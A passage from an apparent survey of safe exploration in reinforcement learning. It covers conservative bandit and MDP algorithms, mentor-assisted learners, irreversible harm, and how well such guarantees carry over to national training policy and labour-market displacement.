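This version leaves out what actually happened after each choice. Suppose teachers leave after only one trial in ten, and the planner's single trial is one of those. The colleges then fall 2 behind what they would have earned, but the constraint includes only the average loss from such a trial, which is 0.2. The planner can therefore be well below the floor in practice without violating the constraint.

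The fixed schedule also ignores how results influence choices. A planner who saw teachers leaving would go back to the current programme, while one who saw them stay might continue with the new one. In the calculation, the planner goes back in both cases.

### How CUCRL2 checks a policy before using it

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety check to UCRL2, a standard algorithm that applies the optimism of UCB to MDPs. It works in stretches of several rounds, and uses a single policy throughout each stretch:

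1. It uses all the data so far, including data from baseline rounds, to work out which rewards and transition probabilities are plausible.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any plausible MDP.
3. It calculates a pessimistic total for this policy and for every other policy it has tried. For each one, this is the lowest plausible long-run average multiplied by the number of rounds, minus an allowance for starting in a bad state.
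4. It adds the known earnings from baseline rounds and compares the result with the floor. If the total is high enough, it runs the new policy for the next stretch. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

The learner must do this check before it knows how long the stretch will last. CUCRL2 therefore makes each stretch at most one round longer than the previous one, so the learner can calculate the largest possible shortfall in advance.

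The allowance in step 3 depends on the MDP being ergodic, which means that every policy eventually reaches every state. No policy can then get stuck, and each policy's long-run average doesn't depend on where it starts. Under the planner's current programme, starting with a shortage of teachers loses 0.2 in each of ten rounds, or 2 in total.

The learner doesn't know this loss for an unfamiliar policy. Garcelon and colleagues bound it by the worst-case travel time Υ, the longest average time that any policy takes to get from any one state to any other. Ordinary UCRL2 needs only a bound on the diameter D, the longest average time between any two states when the learner uses the fastest policy for that trip. In an optimistic estimate, the learner can assume that it will take the fastest route out of a bad state, but a pessimistic estimate of a particular policy has to allow for how slowly that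 policy might leave.

Υ can be much larger than D. Suppose the current programme also has a teacher shortage about once in 1,000 rounds. Υ is then at least 1,000, because the programme takes that long to get from full staffing to a shortage. D is only about 10, since one round of the new programme causes a shortage and ten rounds end it. If the current programme never led to a shortage, Υ would be infinite and the MDP would not be ergodic, so the theorem would not apply. A very reliable baseline can therefore weaken the guarantee or remove it.

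For an MDP with S states and A actions, and a baseline with a long-run average of g, the number of baseline rounds is at most of order

(D + Υ)·√(SAT)/(αg) + S²A·(D + Υ)²/(αg)²,

if we leave out constants and logarithms. In a bandit problem, the corresponding number grows only through a logarithm of T. Here it can grow like √T, partly because each change of policy needs a new allowance for a bad start and the number of changes can itself grow like √T. The total regret is still of order √T, as it is for UCRL2, and the share of rounds on the baseline eventually shrinks towards zero.

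The bound on baseline rounds can be uninformative even over very long horizons. If the colleges have 11 possible states (full staffing and ten stages of hiring), the planner has five programmes and Υ is only 10, the bound exceeds the horizon T until T passes 100 million.

CUCRL2 also assumes that the learner knows the baseline's long-run average and how much its total depends on the starting state. Garcelon and colleagues consider this reasonable because a company has historical data about its current policy. Their argument is convincing for the average, but the planner's records may include few or no teacher shortages, and so provide little evidence of how the current programme performs during one. The learner can estimate both quantities as it goes, but Garcelon and colleagues call their own method for doing so "very pessimistic".

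### Managing a stockroom

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom that holds up to six items. Each month the manager decides how many to order, then random demand arrives. Ordering and storage cost money, and sales bring it in. The baseline policy aims for a stock of four. Its long-run average reward is 0.565 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs of 70,000 months each.

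CUCRL2 began by following the baseline, then mixed in other policies, and eventually learned like UCRL2. The transition took longer when α was smaller. During the first 15,000 months, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint at any tested value of α, while UCRL2 violated it "a significant number of times", especially when α was small.

This is good evidence that the check works, but the simulation used a very simple MDP, a stockroom with seven possible stock levels, and ran for 70,000 months, or more than 5,800 years. The simulated algorithm also re-evaluated its old policies as new data came in, which improves its performance but isn't covered by the regret proof.

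In a harder test, with 121 states and α = 0.001, the learner had to decide when to replace a machine's parts. UCRL2 was below the floor 53% of the time over the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns, while CUCRL2 was never below the floor.

### When every episode starts afresh

The term that grows like √T disappears if the learner regularly returns to the same starting state. In an episodic MDP, the learner returns to the start after every H actions, so the damage from a bad action lasts at most until the end of the episode. An episode on the baseline has the same expected total reward whatever the learner did before, so it adds a fixed amount to the exploration budget, as in a bandit problem.

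Yang and colleagues proved that the extra regret in this setting is at least of order

H³SA·Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)),

where μ0 and Δ0 are now totals for a whole episode. They also gave an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the extra regret doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

The number of baseline episodes can still be large. Suppose a course has ten stages, with five ways to teach each stage and ten possible states for the group. If each stage yields as much as a whole round did before, μ0 is 5 and Δ0 is 1. At α = 0.1, the planner needs about 67,000 baseline episodes, compared with about 670 baseline rounds in the bandit version. The planner has far more to learn because the effect of each teaching method depends on the stage and the state of the group.

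Garcelon and colleagues also tested an unconstrained episodic algorithm on a small grid with a goal and a pit. With α = 0.05, it was below the floor in 83% of the first 300 episodes. A conservative version checks each policy by building a model of the MDP, which is impractical when the state space is continuous.

The algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) estimates a new policy's value without building a model, by applying importance weighting to the results of whole episodes. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically, but any policy the learner considers must overlap enough with those it has already used.

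Resets are only partly realistic for the planner, because each group of trainees is new but the colleges and teachers remain as the last group left them.

### A floor in every episode

In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) require the expected total reward in every episode to stay above a floor. As under a stage-wise constraint, the learner can't carry a surplus forward, so its experiments in each episode can use only that episode's margin above the floor.

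Their algorithm, StepMix, considers policies that follow the baseline for the first part of an episode and then switch to the most promising new policy. It looks for the earliest switch that still meets the floor on a pessimistic estimate, then mixes that policy with the one that switches a step earlier, in proportions that bring the pessimistic estimate down to exactly the floor.

Suppose a course has three modules, each worth 0.5 under the current programme, and the floor is 90% of the current total, or 1.35. The planner knows the value of the current modules but not of the new ones, which might be worth nothing. Replacing only the last module gives a pessimistic total of 1.0, so the planner can use the new last module with probability 0.3, because 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35. Experiments begin at the end of the course, where they can't harm anything later in the same episode. As the planner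 learns more, it can switch to new modules earlier in the course.

Li and colleagues proved that StepMix's regret is at most the ordinary regret for an episodic MDP plus a term that, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't grow with the number of episodes. The main part of this extra term is of order H³SA·Δ0/κ², where κ is the amount by which an episode may fall short of the baseline. This is within a factor of (κ + Δ0)/κ of Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the cumulative constraint. Li and colleagues call that factor constant, but it grows as κ shrinks, so it is larger for a more cautious learner. For the ten-stage course, it is 3 at α = 0.1 and 21 at α = 0.01.

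Another of their algorithms, EpsMix, chooses at random between the baseline and the new policy at the start of each episode. As with the lotteries under a stage-wise limit, only the expected total before the draw has to meet the floor. In small simulated problems with five states and three steps per episode, neither EpsMix nor StepMix violated its constraint, while an unconstrained algorithm did so in early episodes. EpsMix learned slightly faster than StepMix.

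### When harm is separate from reward

The conservative constraint discussed so far in this section concerns reward alone, so the best policy always satisfies it, and the constraint restricts only what the learner does before finding that policy. In a constrained MDP, each action yields a reward and a separate amount of harm. The learner seeks the policy with the greatest expected reward among those whose expected total or long-run average harm stays within a limit. As Daoudi and colleagues note, this limit can therefore rule out the policy that earns the most, even after the learner knows everything about the MDP.

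The most recent results on learning without resets also come from work on constrained MDPs. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether a conservative learner needs an ergodic MDP and whether its regret must depend on the worst-case travel time, and nobody appears to have settled this. UCRL2 requires only that some policy can lead from any state to any other. Most of the new results use a slightly weaker condition, called weakly communicating, which also allows states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The planner's MDP meets this condition even if the current programme never causes a shortage of teachers, because a trial can cause one and the colleges can recover.

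The weaker condition makes learning harder. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) notes that, without ergodicity, it is unclear how to accurately estimate how much a policy's total depends on its starting state. CUCRL2 needs this kind of estimate for its safety check. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) gave a practical algorithm for problems in which features describe the states and actions. Its regret and total excess harm are both of order T^(2/3).

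*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) reduces both to order √T for problems with a limited number of states. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm treats the running total of excess harm as part of the state, and penalises further harm more heavily as that total rises, up to a maximum. The learner must know in advance how far inside the limit some policy can stay.

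Neither result answers the question about ergodicity. Both algorithms can exceed the limit while they learn, and rounds with little harm offset rounds with too much, whereas a conservative learner has to stay above its floor throughout.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do keep expected harm within the limit in every episode, by giving the learner a cautious policy to fall back on. This "prior" policy might come from a simulator or from old data, and it can be far from the best. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up

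harm so far + highest plausible harm from taking the action and then following the prior policy.

The learner takes the proposed action if the harm so far, plus the most harm that the action and the prior policy could together cause, is below the limit. Otherwise it follows the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 4. The learner can go ahead if the action and the prior policy could together cause at most 5 more, but not if they could cause 7, because the total could then reach 11.

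This addresses the problem the planner had after the teachers left. Before taking a new action, the learner estimates how well its fallback would perform from the state that action leads to, instead of assuming the fallback would perform as well as it would have from the start.

The learner plans its experiments in a model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives only a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The learner therefore looks for policies that can earn more without the prior policy having to take over. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect data that narrows the range of plausible harm, so it can gradually show that more policies are safe.

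Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the limit in every episode and regret is at most of order √N multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to learn. N is the number of episodes. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The next state must be a smooth function of the current state and action, plus random noise of a known kind, and the learner must know limits on how complicated the function is and how fast it can change.
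- The prior policy must meet the harm limit under every model that the learner considers plausible at the outset. There is also a limit on its future harm from every state, including states it would never have reached by itself.
- The environment must reset after each episode.

The plausible models have to include the true one. If none of the planner's models included the possibility of teachers leaving, the highest plausible harm would not include that risk either, and the planner would run the trial believing that the current programme would work just as well afterwards.

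In the experiments, the researchers trained prior policies in simulators that differed from the environments where the learner then acted. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks and did at least as well as any other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy came from two million recorded steps. On a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy by the end of training. Over five repetitions, average harm stayed within the limit throughout training.

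These versions estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. The proof doesn't guarantee that such estimates are accurate, so the versions' success is evidence about the method in practice, separate from the theorem. All of them learned over many episodes, with a reset before each one. Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single continuous run, without resets, as an unsolved problem.

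## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Without resets, one bad action can lower every later reward. Suppose the planner can reorganise the training colleges in one of two ways, both with permanent effects. One reform raises the mean outcome to 0.6, while the other drives teachers out of the profession and leaves it at 0.1. The planner has no evidence about which is which.

In a bandit problem, the planner would try both, lose 0.5 in each round spent on the bad one, and then settle on the good one. Here the first choice is final, so choosing at random gives an even chance of losing 0.5 in each of 10,000 rounds, for an expected regret of 2,500. Keeping the current programme gives a regret of 1,000. Both figures grow in proportion to the horizon, so the planner can't guarantee the √T regret that ordinary algorithms achieve.

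*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a two-option problem of this kind "Heaven or Hell". Most research avoids this problem by assuming resets or a way back from every state, or by giving the learner a safe policy in advance. Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask for help.

### Keeping a way back

A learner that knows something about the effects of its actions can limit itself to experiments it could return from. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a policy safe if, when the experiment is halted at a random moment, the learner can still get back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Novice pilots of model helicopters take a similar precaution when they hover low enough to land safely if the engine is cut. Because the learner is unsure what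 its actions will do, the probability is an average over every MDP it considers possible, weighted by plausibility.

Simpler definitions of safety fail. Labelling each action as safe or unsafe doesn't work, because a risk that is acceptable once can become near-certain disaster when repeated. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either, because the learner might know that one of two roads leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which.

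Planning with average probabilities is also a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the only road home is open, and a blocked road stays blocked. The learner's chance of getting home is 80%, however many times it tries. A learner that plans with the average treats every attempt as a new 80% chance, and concludes that it will certainly get home if it keeps trying.

Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition avoids these errors, but deciding whether any policy meets it is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do so quickly in every large problem. Their proof starts from a standard puzzle with a list of switches and conditions. Each condition names three switch positions, at least one of which must hold. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. The proof turns this puzzle into a road home with one stretch for each condition and three lanes in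 each stretch, where a lane is open only if its switch is in the named position. A learner that knows nothing about the switches has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for safe policies would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Their practical method plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. For a road that is open with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), or 0.32 when q is 0.8. If v is the estimated chance of getting home, then

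v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. The method therefore estimates the risk of being stranded at 40%, when it is really 20%. Its errors are always on the cautious side, so the guarantee holds, but a learner that requires a 75% chance of return would turn down a trip that meets its own standard.

This kind of caution can speed up learning. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. Without a safety rule, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. When it was required to keep a 0.98 probability of being able to return, it removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as without the rule. With a required probability of 0.70, it removed about 11 times as much. A rule based only on average probabilities did as badly as no rule.

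If someone can rescue a stranded learner, safety becomes a matter of degree. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) treats a rescue as an action the learner can take, and counts the learner as safer the fewer rescues it needs.

### Reachable and returnable states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) tests a faster method, SafeMDP, on the same Martian terrain. SafeMDP expands a set of safe states much as SafeOpt does, but it also requires that the learner be able to reach each new state from the current safe set and return through states it can already classify as safe.

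Consider a rover on six squares with the heights below. It can drive down any drop but can't safely climb more than 1 unit at a time, and it moves only between squares that share an edge.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 3 (start) | 2 | 0 |
| Lower row | 5 | 2 | 1 |

From the start, the rover can drive to the upper middle square and climb back. The lower left square is too high to reach. The rover can easily enter the upper right square from the upper middle one, but the direct way back is a climb of 2, so SafeMDP keeps it out at first. Once the rover has explored the lower middle square and SafeMDP has inferred that the lower right one is safe, the algorithm has a return route with no climb above 1 and lets the rover enter the upper right square. If the lower right square had a height of 3, the rover would have no safe way back from the upper right one, and SafeMDP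 would never let it enter.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP never makes an unsafe move and eventually explores all the territory it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. On a map of a 120 by 70 metre area, it covered more than 80% of that territory in 525 measurements. A version that did not check whether it could return safely soon had no safe move left. The test used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires.

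The proof assumes a safe start and smooth changes, as SafeOpt does, but also that the rover can correctly predict where each move would take it. The planner can't do this, because knowing the return routes would require already knowing how colleges recover after their teachers leave.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

When the harm is a death or a fatal crash, there is no return route to look for, and the learner's task is to keep the harm from ever happening. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product

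payoff(1) × payoff(2) × … × payoff(T),

which is the chance of getting through the whole run.

If each round carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the average payoff is 0.999 per round, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, the learner needs to keep the risk in each round to about 1 in 100,000.

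The learner can't observe these risks. It sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, and by then it is too late to learn. All its information comes from a mentor. In each round it sees a description of the situation and can ask the mentor, who shows it what to do. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus the learner's.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

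Even so, they proved that a learner must either keep asking questions forever or, in the worst case, almost surely cause a catastrophe. More exactly, if the share of rounds in which it asks one falls to zero as the horizon grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

Suppose the learner has a million rounds and asks the mentor 1,000 questions. Each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time, or in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the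 mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

The learner in this example can't imitate the mentor without asking constant questions, because no answer gives any information about another section. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable, meaning roughly that a learner told the right answer after every prediction would make errors at a rate that falls to zero. The result covers, for example, a doctor who operates whenever a single measurement exceeds some cutoff, provided the cases don't crowd into too narrow a range. A few answers are then enough to show roughly where the cutoff lies.

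Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following, and uses these weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for a similar past case in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to correct the weights.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions small. Each wrong action also adds little risk, because it is close to a case where the mentor did the same thing. With d features describing each situation, total regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/(2d+1)), up to a logarithm, and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question also falls to zero as T grows. For one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner adds about 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe and asks 100,000 questions. The learner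 uses stricter thresholds from the beginning when it expects a longer run, but the risk doesn't fall as the run goes on.

### Earning reward when damage is permanent

The planner wants to avoid catastrophe, but the colleges are also supposed to teach people. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to MDPs that never reset and have some states that are impossible to leave. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state but then follows a separate course. If the mentor chooses the good reform and the learner chooses the ruinous one, the learner's regret includes the loss in every later round.

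The main step is to prove that a learner whose actions add a total risk of at most R in the catastrophe model has regret of at most (T + 1)·R in the MDP. The proof counts reaching different states from the mentor's as a possible catastrophe. At worst, the learner then loses all later reward, which is at most 1 per round. If R shrinks to zero as the horizon T grows, so does the average loss per round.

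Over T rounds with d features, regret and the number of questions are both at most of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), up to logarithms and constants. Ignoring those factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 with one feature and about 530,000 with ten, so a learner with ten features could ask for help in about half of all rounds. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

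The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor. The algorithm does not use the rewards it receives, so it cannot detect that the mentor's policy is mediocre. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the learner can eventually outperform its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires the sets of states and possible environments to be finite.

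### Abstaining when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers a learner that cannot ask for help. It has a policy that works well in familiar cases, and in each round it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always yields 0 and gives no information. Acting yields at most 1, but there is no limit on the possible loss. The reward from acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases, so the worst possible loss grows with the distance from familiar cases.

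One of two impossibility results shows that a learner has to be cautious. If extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying everything once.

The other result shows that caution may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1, and every case is 1,000 away from the familiar ones. Acting might yield 1 every time, or −999. A learner that never acts could miss a total reward of 1,000, but one that acts even once could lose 999. Whatever the learner does, its regret in one of the two situations grows in proportion to the horizon.

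Liaw and Plaut's algorithm succeeds when cases come independently from a fixed distribution. It abstains whenever a case is farther than log T from the familiar ones, where T is the horizon. It divides the remaining cases into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting there is harmful. Because the distribution is fixed, the share of cases beyond log T shrinks to zero as T grows, so average regret also shrinks to zero.

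The guarantee becomes useful only over long horizons. With one feature, the main term in the regret bound is T^(2/3)·(log T)², before constants. Always abstaining can lose at most 1 per round, or T in total, and the bound doesn't fall below T until the horizon passes 20 million rounds.

This algorithm also doesn't avoid every serious harm. With L = 1, it may risk a loss of about 9 in one action over 10,000 rounds, and about 14 over a million, because a longer run gives it more time to make up the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss in their model can be offset if the horizon is long enough. A death is different because no number of later rounds can offset it.

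### Agents that have to try everything

The learners above may miss something good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner that explores enough to rule this out will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their argument concerns asymptotically optimal learners. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such a learner must eventually do as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. This standard is weaker than low regret, because a planner who chose the ruinous reform would still meet it, since nothing better than 0.1 is available afterward.

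The argument needs two more premises. The first is that the true environment does not offer near-perfect reward forever. The second is that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a certain sequence of actions would destroy the learner with at least some fixed probability.

Suppose the learner has tried that sequence nine times and stops. Its observations are consistent with an environment in which the tenth try would bring perfect reward forever. In that environment, stopping would be a permanent mistake, so a learner that is optimal in every environment has to try again. The same reasoning applies after the tenth try and every later one. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000.

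The learner avoids destruction only if it becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The term fits a person or an autopilot, because losing every means of self-destruction would also mean losing most other abilities. Cohen and colleagues note that it doesn't fit a chess program.

The theorem gives no date for the disaster, so a learner with a limited horizon might finish before it happens. A learner can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by not aiming to be optimal in every environment. A Bayesian learner, which weighs possible environments by how probable it thinks they are, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The learner begins with an even chance that the date will never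 come. If it tries the uncertain option in round 100 and gets nothing, that chance rises to 102 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so the learner stops trying that option. Stopping may be a mistake, and whether such a learner avoids traps in general depends on the probabilities it started with.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

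*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives the agent another reason to avoid unfamiliar actions. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall to some large negative number, such as −100. Once it has learned to expect 0.9 a round, a new plan that might raise this to 1 is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of −100 below about 0.1%. When its best plan looks worse than −1, the agent hands control to a mentor. It also does so at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

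Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor in all but slightly more than order T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also proved that if a sufficiently short computer program could recognise an event, the agent acting on its own will not cause that event unless a mentor has caused it before.

No computer can run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when an approximate version would make the same decision about handing over control. If the worst imagined reward is −100, the prediction error is multiplied by 101, so an error of 0.01 in the probabilities of whole histories could change the decision whenever the agent's estimate is within about 1 of the threshold. A worse imagined outcome makes the agent more cautious but also requires more accurate predictions.

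### Recognising permanent harm in advance

A learner that can't experiment freely has to rely on a mentor, abstain, or use what it knows about similar cases. Each of these can fail if nobody recognises the danger beforehand.

A mentor helps only if the mentor's own actions are safe. If they carry a 0.1% risk per round, a learner that imitates them perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues compare Mentee with systems in which a human watches the learner and blocks dangerous actions. They consider blocking better when the human can spot the danger, since it interferes less. In a complicated environment, though, a mentor may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is disastrous. Doing what the mentor would do still protects the learner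 in that case, even though the mentor might approve the same plan if asked whether it was safe. However, the learner also misses good plans that no mentor would try.

Abstaining works only if doing nothing is harmless, as a dose of zero was in the drug trial. If a doctor declines to treat an unfamiliar illness, the patient may die. Abstaining also requires knowing which cases are unfamiliar.

Relying on similar cases can fail where the danger jumps at a threshold, as it could for SafeOpt when trainees lost their benefits after 12 weeks. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good measure of similarity would reflect the jump. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, the measure would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. Their algorithm needs accurate distances from such a measure, though not knowledge of how it works. They compare this requirement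 to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

Suppose each round of a new training programme drives away 1% of the remaining teachers, and the colleges collapse for good when fewer than half are left. That happens in round 69. Until then, outcomes are normal and each round closely resembles the one before. If the planner's records describe the trainees but not the staff, the situation never looks unfamiliar, so nothing prompts the learner to ask for help or abstain. Moldovan and Abbeel's return test and SOOPER's check would also fail to detect the danger if none of the planner's models allowed for teachers leaving.

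Recording staff numbers would help, because the colleges would then look less and less like the ones the mentor had advised on. Whether the learner asked the mentor in time would depend on how large a change it treats as unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future learners might also learn caution from milder harms, as people become more careful with food after food poisoning. The colleges would provide no milder harms to learn from, because outcomes stay normal until the collapse.

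## Whether one society can be treated as a series of trials

A government that wanted to rely on these guarantees might argue as follows. It has an acceptable current policy, some uncertain alternatives and a limit on how much it may lose. So an algorithm that stays within the limit in the model will also do so in the country. That conclusion needs six premises:

- There are many rounds, and they are comparable.
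- Each policy's average effect stays the same.
- Trying a policy on some people doesn't change the outcomes of others.
- Results arrive before the next choice.
- The government can go back to the baseline and get the old results.
- It knows what the baseline yields.

Kitagawa and Rowley (2024), in *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning*, state several of these assumptions. Their social planner treats one person per period from an unchanging population, sees the outcome without delay, and faces a "stable and passive environment". Even under these conditions, their algorithm improved welfare only a little when they ran it on simulated trainees modelled on a large American study of job training. They attribute this to large differences in how individuals respond to training.

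### One national policy a year

By the earlier formula, the planner with five training programmes needs about 1,170 rounds at α = 0.1, 670 of them on the baseline, before experimenting yields a net gain. If each round is a year of national policy, that is about 1,170 years. The tighter version of the formula divides the baseline rounds by four, but the planner still spends about 170 years on the current programme.

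The formula understates how much the planner can learn from each round. It assumes that each round's result has noise with a standard deviation of 1, as if the planner judged a year of national policy by one trainee. A national programme might have a million trainees. If chance affects each trainee independently, the typical error in their average outcome is only 0.001, and a difference of 0.1 between programmes is easy to detect.

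But averaging over people doesn't remove the effect of events that hit everyone at once, such as a recession. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) models each result as the sum of the option's mean, a shock that every option would have shared in that round, and individual noise. A planner who runs one programme nationwide sees only the total. Suppose the shared shock has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent from year to year. If the planner tries two programmes for a year each, the difference between their results has a typical error of 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 takes eight years of each programme, or 40 years for all five. It would take even longer if recessions lasted several years.

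The number of baseline rounds in the formula is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it falls from 670 to about 7 when the standard deviation is 0.1. But the planner must still wait nine years before the first trial, because the yield of an untested programme is unknown. Without noise, the planner could try each of the four alternatives once within 13 to 16 years. With shared shocks, learning which is best would take several decades, and the labour market would probably change in the meantime.

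### Many districts at once

The obvious remedy is to run different programmes in different districts in the same year. Suppose the country has 200 districts of equal size. At α = 0.1, the planner can try untested programmes in 20 of them immediately. Even if all 20 yield nothing, the other 180 districts keep the national total exactly at the floor.

Shared shocks cancel out when the planner compares districts in the same year. If each district also has its own shocks, with a standard deviation of 0.1, running each programme in five districts gives a typical error of about 0.045 after one year and 0.02 after five. The national planner needed eight years of each programme to get an error of 0.05.

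The sample size is now the number of districts, however many people live in them. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives the example of a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries, whose effective sample is at most 100 if it experiments by country. The planner could get a much larger sample by randomising individuals within each district, but only if one person's training doesn't affect another's chance of getting a job.

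### When one person's treatment affects another

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested this in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). The government paid private agencies up to 2,100 euros per person to give intensive job-search help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Three-quarters of the payment depended on the graduate finding and keeping a stable job.

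The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then drew lots within each market to decide who got the offer. This design let them compare people with and without an offer in the same market to see whether the offer helped those who received it, and compare people without an offer across markets to see whether it hurt those who didn't get one.

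Among people without a job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than people in the same markets who were not offered help. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in markets without the programme. The people offered help were therefore only about 0.4 points ahead of people in markets without the programme, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

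The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it didn't clearly increase with the share of people offered help, although displacement predicts that it would. Crépon and colleagues think the study may have lacked the statistical power to detect such an increase, partly because only about a third of those offered help accepted it. The losses were larger in weak labour markets and where graduates competed mainly with one another, which fits the theory. A 2013 summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised tests of social policies, puts the loss at 7.7 points in the most competitive markets.

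Displacement of this size would bias a bandit algorithm's estimates of both the programme and the baseline. Suppose 37% of job seekers would find stable jobs if the programme did not exist, and the planner offers it to half the people in every market. If we take the French estimates at face value, 37.4% of those offered help and 34.9% of the others find stable jobs, an average of 36.15%. The programme appears to beat the baseline by 2.5 points, but it has lowered the share of all job seekers who find stable jobs by 0.85 points.

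The safety check fails as well. Suppose the planner has promised to lose no more than 2% of what the baseline would have earned. From the data, the planner estimates a baseline of 34.9% and a floor of 34.2%, and so appears to be safe. But the true baseline is 37%, which puts the floor at 36.26%, and the planner is already below it. Crépon and colleagues could detect this kind of loss only because they kept the programme out of some markets entirely.

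### Small changes that leave the market alone

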